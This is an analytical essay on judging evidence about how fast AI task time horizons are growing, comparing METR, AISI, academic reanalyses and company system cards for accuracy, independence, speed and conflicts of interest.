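METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is much more certain than its estimate of any single model's horizon. Its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

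If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor. On a logarithmic chart, the line would shift upwards but keep the same slope, so the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

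An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR. METR and AISI have also measured least on long tasks. METR's second set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. AISI had six such tasks and only a few human timings for them. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from AI models' performance, because timing people requires a new study for every benchmark.

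Six runs of the same task also provide much less information than six separate tests, because an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Fithian calculated that if METR's model were right and runs were independent, a given AI would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for its doubling time shows how far the estimate moves when AISI leaves out any one model. It is not a confidence interval, and a different selection of tasks could move the estimate further.

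AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, so that it can compare old and new models. The limit probably makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A preview of Claude Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with the limit.

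### What companies report

A system card describes one model, so an official who wants a growth rate has to compare several cards, but companies change their tests between cards. In its 2025 cards, Anthropic equated certain scores on AI research tasks with anywhere from a few hours to a week of skilled human work. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that most of the automated tests were no longer hard enough for the model, and it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees.

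System cards can include results from outside the company. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included a time-horizon result from METR. An official could not use the same figure on METR's website to corroborate the card, because both report the same measurement.

The same problem arises in the other direction when METR assesses a company from the inside. Its October 2026 study of Anthropic relied on evidence that Anthropic supplied, so the study's agreement with Anthropic's statements about its own pace is only weak corroboration. METR could interview staff and question the evidence, but it reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

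A company's statements are most useful when they go against its interests. Faisal reports that OpenAI's data show the gap METR found in November, with models doing worse on work that requires judgment than on work with a checkable answer. OpenAI sells AI to professionals, so it has little reason to invent that result.

### Speed, access and motives

Sources for checking a forecast appear at different speeds. AI companies usually publish a system card on the day they release a model. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February but published it only after testing two later models, which had already exceeded the trend. Fithian's reanalysis, published in October, used data that ended in May.

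All four kinds of source have a stake in what they report. METR gets more attention and probably more donations if its chart seems important. AISI is easier to justify to the Treasury if AI is becoming dangerous, though it also belongs to a government that wants AI investment. An academic can build a reputation by finding a flaw in a famous chart, so the fact that Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth carries more weight. A company has reason to exaggerate a model's usefulness to customers and to play down abilities that would trigger its own safety rules.

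| Criterion | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the record | METR | It has results for models going back to 2019 |
| Independence from METR's data | AISI | It wrote its own tasks and ran the models itself |
| Analysis of uncertainty | Fithian | He compared several statistical models on data they had not seen |
| Speed | System cards | Companies publish them with the model |
| Access to models | System cards | Companies can test any version, with any budget |
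| Ease of checking | METR | It publishes its run results and code, while AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks |

Officials in the Canadian experiments found academic sources the most credible. But academic work does worst on speed and access, the qualities that matter most to an official with a question about this month's model. An analyst who trusted academic sources most could end up with a careful account of models that companies had already replaced.

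### Agreement and credentials

A professor keeps the title after publishing a wrong estimate, so the title does little to separate that person's right figures from the wrong ones. Journal reviewers can catch mistakes in an argument, but they don't usually rerun the models.

AISI ran its own tests, which could have contradicted METR's result. A university affiliation can't provide that kind of check. If METR's estimate of 4.2 months were a quirk of its software tasks, and AISI's result were equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 14 months, the chance of the two landing within half a month of each other would have been about 8%. If both were measuring a trend common to software and cybersecurity, the chance might have been 50%. Agreement this close would then multiply the odds of a common trend by six. The range and the 50% are invented for illustration.

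The true multiplier is smaller, because AISI and METR aren't fully independent. AISI took its method from METR and has given METR money. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI developed, but this probably matters little. When METR ran five models on both Inspect and its old system, the horizons differed only modestly, although two of the models did significantly better on the old system. The biggest limitation is the shared method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans and mostly uses tasks with a clear right answer. If that is a poor way to measure progress towards automating real work, officials can't detect the problem by comparing AISI's results with METR's.

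The agreement is also recent. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, when METR's first task set gave about five and a half months for models since 2023. AISI's estimate moved closer to METR's after it collected more results and concentrated on models since late 2024. The match is therefore good evidence that task length has been doubling in months rather than years, but much weaker evidence that the doubling time is 4.2 months rather than, say, 5.5.

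### How official documents describe METR

In two publications, AISI, a government body, cites the forecasting group METR alongside its own results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls METR a "non-profit", credits it with the method behind the cybersecurity chart, and cites "external research" by METR suggesting that the trend extends to mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming. The later post calls METR "a research non-profit" that studies software, a skill "related to cyber, but broader".

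AISI attaches much the same caveats to its own results as to METR's. It warns that doubling times "may not map exactly to other domains", that its report "should not be read as a forecast", and that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It doesn't mention whether a journal has reviewed METR's work, and it doesn't name METR's donors. AISI is one of them, so it should have disclosed its gift beside the comparison. Readers would probably have trusted the agreement between AISI's and METR's results slightly less, but they could have judged it for themselves.

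The summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is less careful about naming sources. It puts open models four to eight months behind proprietary ones "according to external data", so a minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether the data came from a forecasting group, a company or a university.

The International AI Safety Report also uses METR's chart, so an analyst who counted that report, AISI's comparison and METR's website as three sources would have only two sets of measurements. A better briefing note would be: "AISI found a doubling time of 4.7 months on its own cybersecurity tasks. METR's software results, which AISI analysed for the same period, imply 4.2 months. Both used METR's method, and AISI has funded METR."

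### Extending the trend

These measurements describe models that already exist, so their agreement doesn't corroborate a forecast. If METR, AISI, an academic and a company all extend the trend to 2028, they share the assumption that whatever has driven the growth will continue, and they will all be wrong if it doesn't. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working week, month or year. It presents its dates as an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues. Its date ranges also leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks.

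Even if the trend continues, the dates depend as much on the starting point as on the rate. Starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months and in spring 2028 if it is seven months. But the range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 3.6 doublings, or some 15 months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling.

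A well-supported trend can quickly mislead a forecaster, as Cotra found. In January 2026 she noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she guessed 24 to allow for some acceleration. Within weeks METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Progress could also slow without METR or AISI noticing at once, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours and METR's second set is nearly exhausted.

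The type of task is another reason for doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on why models have improved so fast at coding and mathematics. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. In METR's November tests of judgment, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who together with Arvind Narayanan argued against using probabilities of catastrophe, welcomed these tests and said that much more work was needed.

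Fithian sees no reason in advance why the roughly steady relationship between human time and difficulty should hold for tasks longer than those in the current range, which extends to about 30 hours. If difficulty barely rose with length beyond that point, the time horizon would jump without much improvement in the models, and if difficulty rose steeply, the time horizon would stall while the models kept improving.

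Evidence about the causes of progress would help an official more than another chart of task length. Epoch AI's figures on computing power, for example, don't depend on METR's tasks or human completion times. If companies were still adding computing power at the usual pace, that would be a separate reason to expect task length to keep growing, though it wouldn't show by how much.
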